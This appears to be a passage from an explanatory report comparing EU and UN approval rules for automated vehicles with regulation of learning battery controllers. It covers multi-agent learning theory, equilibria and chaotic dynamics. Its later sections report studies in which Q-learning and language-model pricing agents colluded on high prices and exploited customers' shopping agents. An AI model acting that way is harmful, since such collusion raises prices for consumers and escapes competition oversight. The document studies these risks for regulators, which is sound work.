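Automated driving is a close parallel to the battery grid. A manufacturer needs approval before its vehicles go into service, simulation supplies part of the evidence, and the result of every trip depends on what other people and machines do. The driving rules address both coverage, as EASA's requirement does, and credibility, as the FDA's procedure does, in a single approval. The European Union has had such rules since 2022. A United Nations body adopted another set in June 2026, but the version for countries with type approval is not yet in force.

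### The EU's list of scenarios

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that stay within a predefined area or follow a fixed route, as well as automated parking. Under this procedure, called type approval, an authority assesses one design and the manufacturer can then register many copies of it.

The regulation sorts its test scenarios into three types. Nominal scenarios are ordinary encounters, such as a car ahead slowing down. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions, such as low sun glaring into the cameras, and failure scenarios involve a fault in the vehicle or its driving system. The Commission lists a minimum set of scenarios and fixes numerical values for some of them. Manufacturers must use every listed scenario that falls within the vehicle's operational design domain.

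For example, suppose a slower car cuts into the lane ahead. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds, $v_{\text{rel}}$. The automated vehicle has to avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the time the vehicle needs to start braking (0.1 seconds), $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force, and $\beta$ is the strongest braking the rule assumes. For most vehicles, $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds and $\beta$ is 6 metres per second squared. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, $\tau$ is 0.12 seconds and $\beta$ is 2.4 metres per second squared, so it needs a much longer gap. Multiplying each threshold by the speed difference gives the gap in metres.

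| Speed difference (km/h) | Threshold, most vehicles | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 60 | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Below the threshold, the vehicle may aim to soften the crash instead of avoiding it, provided the manufacturer shows that this is safer. The formula thus separates crashes a good controller should prevent from those no controller could. It applies in any weather, although no car can brake at 6 metres per second squared on ice. A manufacturer would have to make the vehicle drive slowly enough on ice to keep speed differences small, or exclude ice from the operational design domain.

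A battery regulator could write a similar rule. If the applicant's battery needs ten seconds to respond and can then cut its output by one megawatt per second, removing 20 megawatts takes 30 seconds. The regulator could require the controller to prevent any overload of up to 20 megawatts that it can foresee at least 30 seconds ahead.

Manufacturers may depart from the Commission's values if they document their assumptions and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. Monitoring data from vehicles in service must support those assumptions. A new design has no such data when it first comes up for approval, so the authority has to judge the assumptions on other grounds.

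The manufacturer has to generate its own scenarios for situations that the Commission did not list, and document its method. The regulation describes two ways to generate scenarios. Experts can work out which events would be hazardous, or engineers can extract scenarios from recorded data. Under the regulation, the values in critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those "already observed in documented data bases".

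The approval authority chooses which combinations of values, such as vehicle speed, obstacle type and lane curvature, to use in its own tests. These must provide "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation does not define coverage or set a figure for it. An assessment may use minimum coverage thresholds but does not have to. This gives an authority more freedom than the pairwise rule would, but makes it harder for a manufacturer to know in advance how much testing is enough.

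The list of physical tests includes situations such as a cyclist crossing the lane at 15 kilometres per hour, but it doesn't specify how many times to repeat each one. At 95 percent confidence, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. These tests can expose a vehicle that plainly doesn't work as the manufacturer described, but they can't measure how often a good one fails.

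### What counts as safe enough

The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. The manufacturer has to pass this comparison for the overall risk and for each safety-relevant scenario.

The scenario comparison prevents an improvement in one situation from hiding harm in another. Suppose human drivers cause ten serious crashes in a given amount of driving, eight with other cars and two with cyclists. If an automated vehicle causes four of each, the total falls from ten to eight, but crashes with cyclists double. The vehicle would pass the overall comparison and fail the one for cyclists. Similarly, the applicant's controller might reduce overloads on ordinary evenings but add them in storms, which is a reason to keep the results for its two held-back sets separate.

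A footnote to the regulation suggests an overall figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which the Commission derived from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures. Under the 3/n limit, showing a rate below this figure through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Until 2026, EU rules limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years, so no manufacturer could produce this evidence on the road before approval. Simulation could supply the hours, but a record without deaths would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces fatal situations.

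### Who runs the simulations

The manufacturer runs the simulations, and the authority reviews the documents, makes spot checks, and conducts or witnesses a minimum set of physical tests. Type approval may use simulations, a test track and public roads, but it may not rely on simulation alone, and a manufacturer can't replace the required physical tests with simulated ones. The manufacturer also remains responsible for showing that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions within the operational design domain.

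Simulation is most useful for situations that are difficult to set up on a track or a real road. Before the results can be accepted, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation toolchain (the linked programs used to run the tests) is credible. The regulation lists five properties to examine: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The assessment should end by defining the "envelope" within which the results may support an approval.

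Several requirements match fields in the battery company's specification. The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to the set-up that produced it. Simulations with random elements must allow an exact rerun, which in practice means keeping the seeds. The manufacturer must also state how much their results vary, describe the data it used to validate the simulator, and explain how it calibrated the models. An examiner with access to this material would be much better placed than one who had only the Caltrans report. However, the manufacturer keeps some of the most detailed safety analysis, which it must make available for inspection but doesn't have to hand over.

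Other requirements leave more to judgement. The manufacturer has to justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results, and the credibility principles set no numerical limit. The manufacturer also has to choose enough validation scenarios to show that the toolchain will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation ...". No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this. The manufacturer can give a physical argument for extending the results, but that is weaker evidence than a measurement.

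The regulation also treats the skill of the people who validate and use the simulator as part of the simulator's credibility. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Literally, this means the authority must not replace its own opinion with the manufacturer's. But the drafters may have meant that it must not overrule the manufacturer, since the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own quality procedures.

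### The parking rules of 2026

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. This was a step towards removing the limit of 1,500 registrations, starting with valet parking. The maximum speed is 30 kilometres per hour, and the manufacturer may have to set a lower one for a narrow car park.

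Responsibilities are clearer than in the 2022 text. The Commission lists the basic scenarios, the manufacturer selects those relevant to the operational design domain, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require more scenarios. The car must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, including in cut-ins that were previously exempt under the thresholds. This rule is easier to meet at parking speeds than on a motorway.

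A manufacturer's own description of its system can limit a test. Several tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies the object's size, and testers place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the bottom of a ramp. If the manufacturer specifies an object one metre tall, these tests will not reveal whether the system overlooks a crawling child. The general duty to avoid all collisions still covers the child, and the authority can request an extra test if someone thinks of this case.

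The battery company could influence its own tests in a similar way. If it set the threshold for a "relevant" price change at the smallest change its controller responds to, the controller would respond to every relevant change by definition. A regulator should base such limits on the harm they could allow, such as a collision with a child or an overloaded power line, and then check whether the system can meet them.

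### The UN rules and the safety case

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two versions because countries regulate vehicles differently. The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. The Global Technical Regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

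The UN Regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months of the notice. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, Francois Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party, also gives January 2027 as the expected date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force roughly one month away, which can't be right for the UN Regulation.

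The Global Technical Regulation depends on national decisions. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA says in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member country is expected to start adopting all or part of the text, and that a country that finds it can't must give its reasons in writing. In January, China's representative told the working party that her country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

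In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides the safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

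The battery company might claim that its controller adds overloads on no more than 0.1 percent of ordinary days. It would argue that the controller passed in 3,000 randomly drawn environments, that the simulator reproduces measured line flows, and that the five stand-ins behave like the real rivals. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence. Listing the parts separately makes it easy to see that the third is the weakest, which a list of passed tests would not show.

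The format suits an industry whose products vary widely. A robotic taxi in a city and a driverless truck on a motorway share few scenarios, so a fixed list would either omit important ones or require both vehicles to be tested on irrelevant ones. But the format also makes results harder to compare. Two assessors can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is convincing, and the benchmark in the UN rules, a competent human driver, allows such disagreement.

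Mutual recognition makes each assessment more important. At the January session, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore accept a vehicle based on simulations that its own officials may not be equipped to judge.

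This matters most where road users behave differently. A simulator calibrated on drivers in one country may predict traffic poorly in another, even if the physics of braking is the same. The battery company would face a similar problem if it used an approval from one regional grid in another. The power-flow equations would still hold, but the five stand-ins would represent companies that don't operate there.

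The UN rules also include confirmatory tests, which an assessor uses to check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal of 30 April 2026 on how to choose the scenarios. The assessor may start from the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain, and can take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

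Testing outside the domain is useful because real conditions can exceed its limits. If the battery company limits its approval to four line outages, an assessor could simulate a fifth and check that the controller detects this and hands over to a simple backup. But an assessor who draws scenarios only from the company's claims is unlikely to find a hazard that the company overlooked, such as the diverted diesel vehicles in the Caltrans example.

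The monitoring duties are meant to catch some of what testing misses. Manufacturers must monitor and report on how their vehicles perform in service, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. For a controller that interacts with others, this monitoring may provide the only evidence of how those others respond to it, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### How the tests treat other drivers

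The EU's 2022 regulation distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In open-loop testing, the surroundings don't respond to the vehicle's actions, as when engineers replay recorded traffic. In closed-loop testing, simulated objects do respond. A test meets the closed-loop definition if a simulated driver brakes when the automated car pulls out, even if that driver follows a fixed rule and learns nothing.

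The physical tests mostly use targets that follow a plan, such as a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour. In one parking test, a person drives another vehicle past just as the automated car would pull out of its space. Fixed behaviour makes tests safe and repeatable, and lets an authority compare two vehicles under the same conditions.

Some rules describe another driver with a few numbers. When an automated vehicle turns at a junction, the regulation assumes that an approaching driver with right of way takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the turning vehicle must leave enough time for that. These numbers are cautious assumptions about a person who has to brake unexpectedly, and they do not cover how another automated vehicle decides whether to slow down, speed up or change lanes.

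One required test comes close to an interaction between two decision-makers. In it, the automated vehicle has to respond when another vehicle starts moving into the same space in the lane between them. If both vehicles used the same policy of abandoning the manoeuvre, waiting one second and trying again, they could repeat this indefinitely when there is no other traffic. A test with a human driver or a scripted vehicle would probably not reveal the problem, because the other vehicle would eventually take the space or leave it.

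This matters because type approval allows a manufacturer to put many copies of one policy on the same roads. The regulation requires a vehicle to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place, when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or has a serious failure. The tests must also show that it doesn't block the road by doing this too often. These requirements are sensible for a single vehicle, but if a network failure made 200 vehicles in one city stop at the same time, they might obstruct ambulances even though each had stopped in a safe place. None of the listed tests involves a fleet of that size.

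Traffic law already solves part of the coordination problem for cars. When two cars approach a junction, one usually has right of way, and a test can check whether the other gives way. The battery grid in the running example has no such convention. If a line is about to carry 20 megawatts too much and each of the six controllers removes 20 megawatts on its own, together they remove 120 megawatts. Each controller would still pass a test in which it handled the excess alone. The grid's regulator would need to either write a rule for who responds first or test the six together.

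The EU regulation does not yet cover direct coordination between vehicles of different makes. Its introduction gives the example of platooning, in which several vehicles follow one another closely. Platooning needs a common data format, and the Commission excluded it because work on that format was still under way in 2022. If a driving system uses continuous learning, the manufacturer has to document how the system processes data. This documentation concerns the vehicle under test, so the authority cannot learn from it whether other road users or other manufacturers' systems will change in response.

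According to GlobalAutoRegs, a follow-up group of UN negotiators is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda includes interactions with other road users, in-service monitoring and end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions.

### Which parts of the 2022 proposal already exist

The driving rules already contain much of what Gilbert and colleagues asked for, although they were not written for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The table compares the three sets of rules.

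| Question | EU rules (2022) | EU parking rules (2026) | UN rules (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the situations? | The Commission sets a minimum; the manufacturer adds others | The Commission lists them, the manufacturer selects, and the authority may add more | The manufacturer, in its safety case; the assessor, for confirmatory tests |
| Who sets their range? | The Commission fixes some values; the authority chooses combinations for its tests | The manufacturer specifies several limits; the authority may add conditions | The operational design domain and safety case guide the choice |
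| Who runs the tests? | The manufacturer simulates; the authority conducts or witnesses physical tests | The authority or its technical service assesses the system | The manufacturer tests; the assessor confirms |
| What counts as a pass? | No more risk than manual driving, overall and in each scenario | Criteria set by the authority; no collisions in the vehicle's path | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a competent human driver |
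| How do other road users behave? | Mostly scripted in physical tests; responsive in closed-loop simulation | They follow planned movements in the collision and right-of-way tests | Interactions are on the agenda for December 2026 |

The EU regulation is most developed on the types of environment and their range. It has categories of scenario, limits for some factors, and a procedure for adding situations that the list omits. It also details what a manufacturer must show before anyone relies on its simulator, which the white paper did not. The regulation is least developed on the number of environments. An authority can ask for more tests, but the EU's list doesn't connect the number of runs to the failure rate the manufacturer must demonstrate. Adding the 3/n limit, or a similar calculation, would be a small change, but it would greatly affect how much simulated evidence manufacturers need.

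The white paper's other two requests have partial equivalents. Gilbert and colleagues wanted designers to compare a learned system with conventional techniques and to contain losses. The EU regulation requires a comparison with manual driving, though to establish safety rather than to justify the use of learning. A limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year helps contain losses by restricting how many vehicles a flaw in one design can affect. The battery regulator's cap of five megawatts would serve the same purpose. The parking rules show that such caps come under pressure once a product is ready for large-scale sale.

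None of the scenarios listed in the 2022 regulation requires another road user that learns, but the closed-loop definition would allow a manufacturer to put several learning drivers into its simulator. The manufacturer would then have to show that these drivers are credible. The regulation's method for doing so relies on calibration and comparison with real data, and both go out of date when a simulated driver keeps learning. A manufacturer could validate how a simulated driver learns rather than its behaviour at one moment, but that would require records of real drivers or controllers adapting to a new automated vehicle, and those records can't exist until the vehicle is on the road.

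## Why is a test against fixed agents not enough?

An applicant that tests its controller against five stand-ins learns how one policy performs against five others. The argument against relying on that result has three steps.

1. The test estimates the return $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, or the matching failure rate $F(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, for the co-player policies $\pi_{-i}$ that the applicant chose.
2. Deployment changes what the real co-players earn, which gives them a reason to switch to other policies, $\pi'_{-i}$.
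3. The public then lives with $F(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i})$, which nobody has measured.

The first step is true by definition, but the second depends on the market. In the earlier price example, electricity at six o'clock sells for 200 dollars per megawatt-hour minus one dollar for every megawatt the batteries discharge, and electricity at nine sells for 120. Suppose four of the five rivals sell at six, each discharging 20 megawatts, so the price at six is also 120. When the applicant discharges another 20 megawatts at six, the price drops to 100. Each of the four rivals now earns 2,000 dollars at six and could earn 2,400 at nine, so a controller that learns from its revenue will tend to move to nine. Freezing the applicant's own policy does not prevent this, because it is the rivals' policies that change.

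The new outcome isn't necessarily worse. If one rival moves to nine, the line carries less power at six and the price at that hour recovers. If all four move on the same evening and join the rival already at nine, 100 megawatts arrive at that hour. The test can't distinguish these cases because neither occurred in it.

The argument fails in some situations. A rival that runs a fixed scheduling program can't respond, although its owner can replace the program after a bad month. The applicant's effect may also be too small to matter to anyone, as it was under the earlier cap of five megawatts. This second exception is weaker than it looks, because a hundred small newcomers can together move a price that none of them could move alone.

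The most dependable exception is a safety property that holds whatever the others do:

$$\max_{\pi_{-i}} F(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le \text{the permitted failure rate}.$$

The earlier proof about the battery's minimum charge has this form, but an applicant can rarely prove anything similar about the whole grid.

### Three approved controllers and one reserve

Suppose the grid operator holds 100 megawatts in reserve, spare generation that can start quickly when supply falls short. When the price drops suddenly, the applicant's controller switches from discharging at 20 megawatts to charging at 20, which shifts the grid's balance by 40 megawatts. The reserve covers this, and the controller passes its test.

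Two rivals then apply with controllers that have learned the same response. Each passes the same test, against stand-ins that ignore the price drop.

| Controllers that respond | Shift (megawatts) | Reserve left (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 120 | −20 |
| 6 | 240 | −140 |

The regulator asked whether each controller's shift $s_i$ was within the reserve $R$, and all three approvals answered that question correctly. But safety requires $\sum_i s_i \le R$, where the sum covers all the controllers that may respond together. Manheim's model of several agents pushing a system past a threshold has the same structure.

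The controllers respond together because they observe the same price and learn from similar rewards, none of which includes the reserve. If each of six controllers responded in 10 percent of five-minute periods, independently of the others, three or more would respond together in about 1.6 percent of periods. If all six responded to the same signal instead, they would respond together in 10 percent of periods.

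A test with frozen co-players could have caught this failure if two of the five stand-ins had the same response. But the applicant would have had to guess that response, because the other two controllers might not have learned it yet when the first came up for approval.

The regulator could instead divide the 100-megawatt reserve among the batteries. With six batteries, each could shift at most 16.7 megawatts, and the total would stay within 100 whatever policies the batteries learned. Each battery could then be tested separately against its own limit. However, this leaves capacity unused, because a battery that responds alone could safely shift 40 megawatts. When a seventh battery connects, every share falls to 14.3 megawatts, so the regulator has to reopen six old approvals to grant a new one.

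### Thirty-five places to settle

A regulator might hope to skip the learning process and test only the policies it ends with. The natural candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

The battery market has too many equilibria for this to work simply. If $k$ batteries sell at six o'clock, each receives $200 - 20k$ dollars per megawatt-hour. No battery earns more by moving to another time when $k$ is 3 or 4. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six batteries and 15 ways to choose four, so the market has 35 equilibria, not counting those in which controllers randomise.

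The differences between the equilibria can matter for safety. Suppose three of the batteries sit behind a local line that carries only 50 megawatts. The line overloads whenever all three sell at six, which happens in 4 of the 35 equilibria. An applicant that tests only one of the other 31 will report that the grid is safe.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that games typically have many equilibria and that choosing among them raises further conceptual and computational problems. Which one the agents reach may depend on who connected first or on the random numbers used in training. With six batteries and two selling times, the possible outcomes are easy to list by hand, but when each battery has thousands of possible charging schedules, finding even one equilibrium can be laborious.

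### What the impossibility theorems prove

The controllers may also never reach an equilibrium. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies "uncoupled" learning rules, under which a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. This fairly describes six competing companies, since the applicant can see when its rivals sell but doesn't know what their contracts pay. Reinforcement learners often have even less information, because they perceive other agents only through the rewards they receive, as *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* explains.

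No uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium across certain families of games, even if every game has exactly one equilibrium. One proof of this uses three players in a ring. Each chooses between two options and wants to differ from the next player. In the basic game, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose either option with probability one half.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability moves, say from 0.50 to 0.51, because player 3's payoffs depend on what player 1 does. The other two probabilities stay at 0.50. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must then leave player 1 at 0.51. But player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so its rule must also leave it at 0.51 in the basic game, where the equilibrium is 0.50. Player 1 therefore doesn't tend to correct its own small errors, and by symmetry neither do the others.

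Hart and Mas-Colell turn this into a contradiction with the matrix $J$ that describes how small deviations grow or shrink. Its diagonal entries are the players' responses to their own deviations, and all three are zero. The diagonal of a matrix sums to the same total as its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, so

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 0.$$

An equilibrium is stable in the required sense only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if the eigenvalues sum to zero.

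The result covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond to the current state. Hart and Mas-Colell list several exceptions. Uncoupled rules can converge in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player potential games, where a single function describes both players' incentives. They can also reach correlated equilibria, where players' choices may depend on a shared signal, such as a published rota for who sells when. Some uncoupled rules spend most of their time near a Nash equilibrium but keep leaving it. Milionis and colleagues report that one of the random rules in Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, converges to approximate equilibria.

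Milionis and colleagues drop the condition about payoffs. They consider all deterministic rules without memory, including those that use complete information about the game, and give a game in which no such rule converges, in their sense, to the set of equilibria. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. They extend the result to approximate equilibria in a family of nearby games, for errors up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

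The 2022 theorem is narrower than it sounds. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, 2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, point out that a trivial rule, which picks an equilibrium and goes straight to it, reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. The theorem excludes only a stricter kind of convergence to exact equilibria, and its proof needs a degenerate game, one whose payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. The trivial rule is useless because a player has to compute the equilibrium before taking the first step, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has a similar flaw, but they have proved it only for particular types of rule, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

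A few games in which learning fails are enough to prove an impossibility theorem, but such games may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games that have an equilibrium without randomisation. No simple learning rule finds such an equilibrium in all of these games, but when there are many players, one simple rule finds it in all but an exponentially small fraction of them.

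The theorems rule out a general guarantee that controllers will settle at an equilibrium, but they don't imply that any particular grid is unpredictable. A company that wants to test only the equilibrium has to show that controllers like these settle there in a market like this one.

### Chaos at six o'clock

Learning that doesn't settle may cycle or become chaotic. In chaotic learning, tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. This can happen even in very small games. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found chaos when two reinforcement learners played rock-paper-scissors, though some starting points led to simple paths. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found it with two players and two options each, but also notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

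Adding players seems to make play less stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, generated games with random payoffs in which players favoured actions that would have worked well in the past. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which play reliably reached a single stable point shrank towards nothing. In some three-player runs, the probability of a given action varied over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. Play was more stable when players forgot the past quickly. Payoffs in an electricity market aren't random, so these results can't be used to forecast how one would behave.

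The nearest theoretical match to the batteries is a traffic model. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, consider a large population that chooses between two routes, each of which gets slower as more people use it. This is a potential game, the kind in which learning is supposed to behave well. After each round, everyone shifts some probability away from the route that cost more. If $x_n$ is the share on the first route in round $n$ and $b$ is its equilibrium share, then

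$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1 - x_n)\,e^{a(x_n - b)}}.$$

The number $a$ grows with total demand and learning speed. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1 - a\,b(1-b)$. For an even split ($b = 0.5$), the factor is $1 - a/4$, so deviations die out if $a$ is below 8 and grow if it is above 8.

In this example, two selling times replace the routes, and hundreds of small batteries with a combined output of 120 megawatts replace the six batteries. We assume that the price falls equally fast with supply at both times. With a starting share of 60 percent at six o'clock, the formula gives these shares.

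| Day | Share at six, $a = 4$ (%) | Share at six, $a = 12$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 31 |
| 3 | 50 | 81 |
| 4 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 93 |
| 6 | 50 | 7 |
| 7 | 50 | 93 |

The batteries settle almost at once with slower learning, but faster learning makes them overcorrect together. Before long, about 112 megawatts arrive at one of the two times every evening, which would overload a 100-megawatt line.

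Monthly averages would hide the problem. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average share converges to the equilibrium value even when the daily share never does. Here, the average load at six is a comfortable 60 megawatts.

Whether the market crosses the threshold also depends on the total size of all the batteries. At $a = 6$ the batteries settle, so a test would show a stable market. If the number of batteries doubles, $a$ becomes 12 and the market becomes unstable, even though no company has changed its software. Slower learning would restore stability, but only until the number of batteries grew too large again. When the equilibrium split is uneven, high enough demand leads to chaos instead of a regular alternation.

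Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that chaos can occur even when agents learn at different speeds and start with different beliefs. Both papers assume one family of learning rules, and their main models have only two options and give each agent a negligible share of the total. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to any number of options and to finite populations with many agents. Based on these models, a battery regulator could monitor the speed of learning and the combined size of the learners, but the number 8 is specific to this formula and does not describe any real grid.

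### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Learners can also settle into stable behavior that still causes harm. In the best-known demonstration, from economics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had learning programs set prices in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). In the baseline, two identical firms repeatedly set prices at the same time and face predictable demand.

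The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of how much profit action $a$ will eventually bring in state $s$. Here the action is a price, and the state is a record of recent prices. After each round, with profit $r$ and new state $s'$, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much weight new experience gets, and $\delta$ discounts future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. It has no instruction to collude, has no way to communicate with the other program, and starts with no information about the market.

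The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program undercut the other, a limited period of punishment followed, then prices gradually recovered. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four firms. It also persisted despite differences in costs and random changes in demand.

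This counts as collusion in the economist's sense because of the punishments. In earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could remember and retaliate. A program without memory can't punish, so those results may reflect a failure to learn. A regulator could draw the same distinction by forcing one program to cut its price and watching whether the others punish it.

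A test against fixed rivals would probably miss the problem, because the high price depends on both programs and their shared history. A program facing a stand-in that always charges the competitive price might well charge a low price too and look harmless. Freezing the programs after training wouldn't help either, because they would keep the strategies they had already learned.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real markets. One objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning. At one decision every five minutes, 300,000 repetitions would take almost three years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that prices begin to rise much earlier. A company could also do most of the training in a simulator, but the program would then be learning against the company's guesses about its rivals. Another objection is that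 competitors may be able to exploit such simple learners.

The way programs explore also matters. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) analysed "asynchronous" programs, which update only the estimate for the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically, and that such programs do learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly. For a regulator, this means that a technical setting few people would think to report can affect the conclusion. Calvano and colleagues describe algorithmic collusion as a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

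Field evidence is scarcer because firms rarely disclose their pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its own customers, but it fits the idea that the effect comes from programs interacting. However, the researchers had to infer adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't inspect the software to see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

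### Language models as co-players

Recent experiments replace Q-learning with language models, which avoid the long training period because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this motivated the first experimental study of such pricing agents, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. They found that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly innocuous changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. If a battery company used a language model, its environment specification would need to include the full instructions for every co-player as well as the name of the model.

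Such agents can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and remembered earlier rounds. Without communicating directly, the firms divided the market by specialising in different goods. The paper also cites work from 2026 in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Similarly, on the battery grid, three companies might keep to six o'clock and the other three to nine, which could be good for the line but bad for consumers.

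These experiments mostly use identical or nearly identical agents in simplified markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms differ in their models, private instructions, update schedules and data, and examines whether collusion survives these differences. A regulator's test has the same problem. If all five stand-ins run on the same model, the test may show coordination that would break down among real rivals. It may also miss real coordination if the stand-ins use different models but the companies buy theirs from one supplier.

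### The flash crash as an example

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the crash to trading algorithms that "fed off each other's optimized policies".

The cause of the 2010 flash crash is disputed. In a joint report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced its start to one large investor's automated program, which sold 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars into an already volatile market. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but there is still disagreement about how much his orders mattered.

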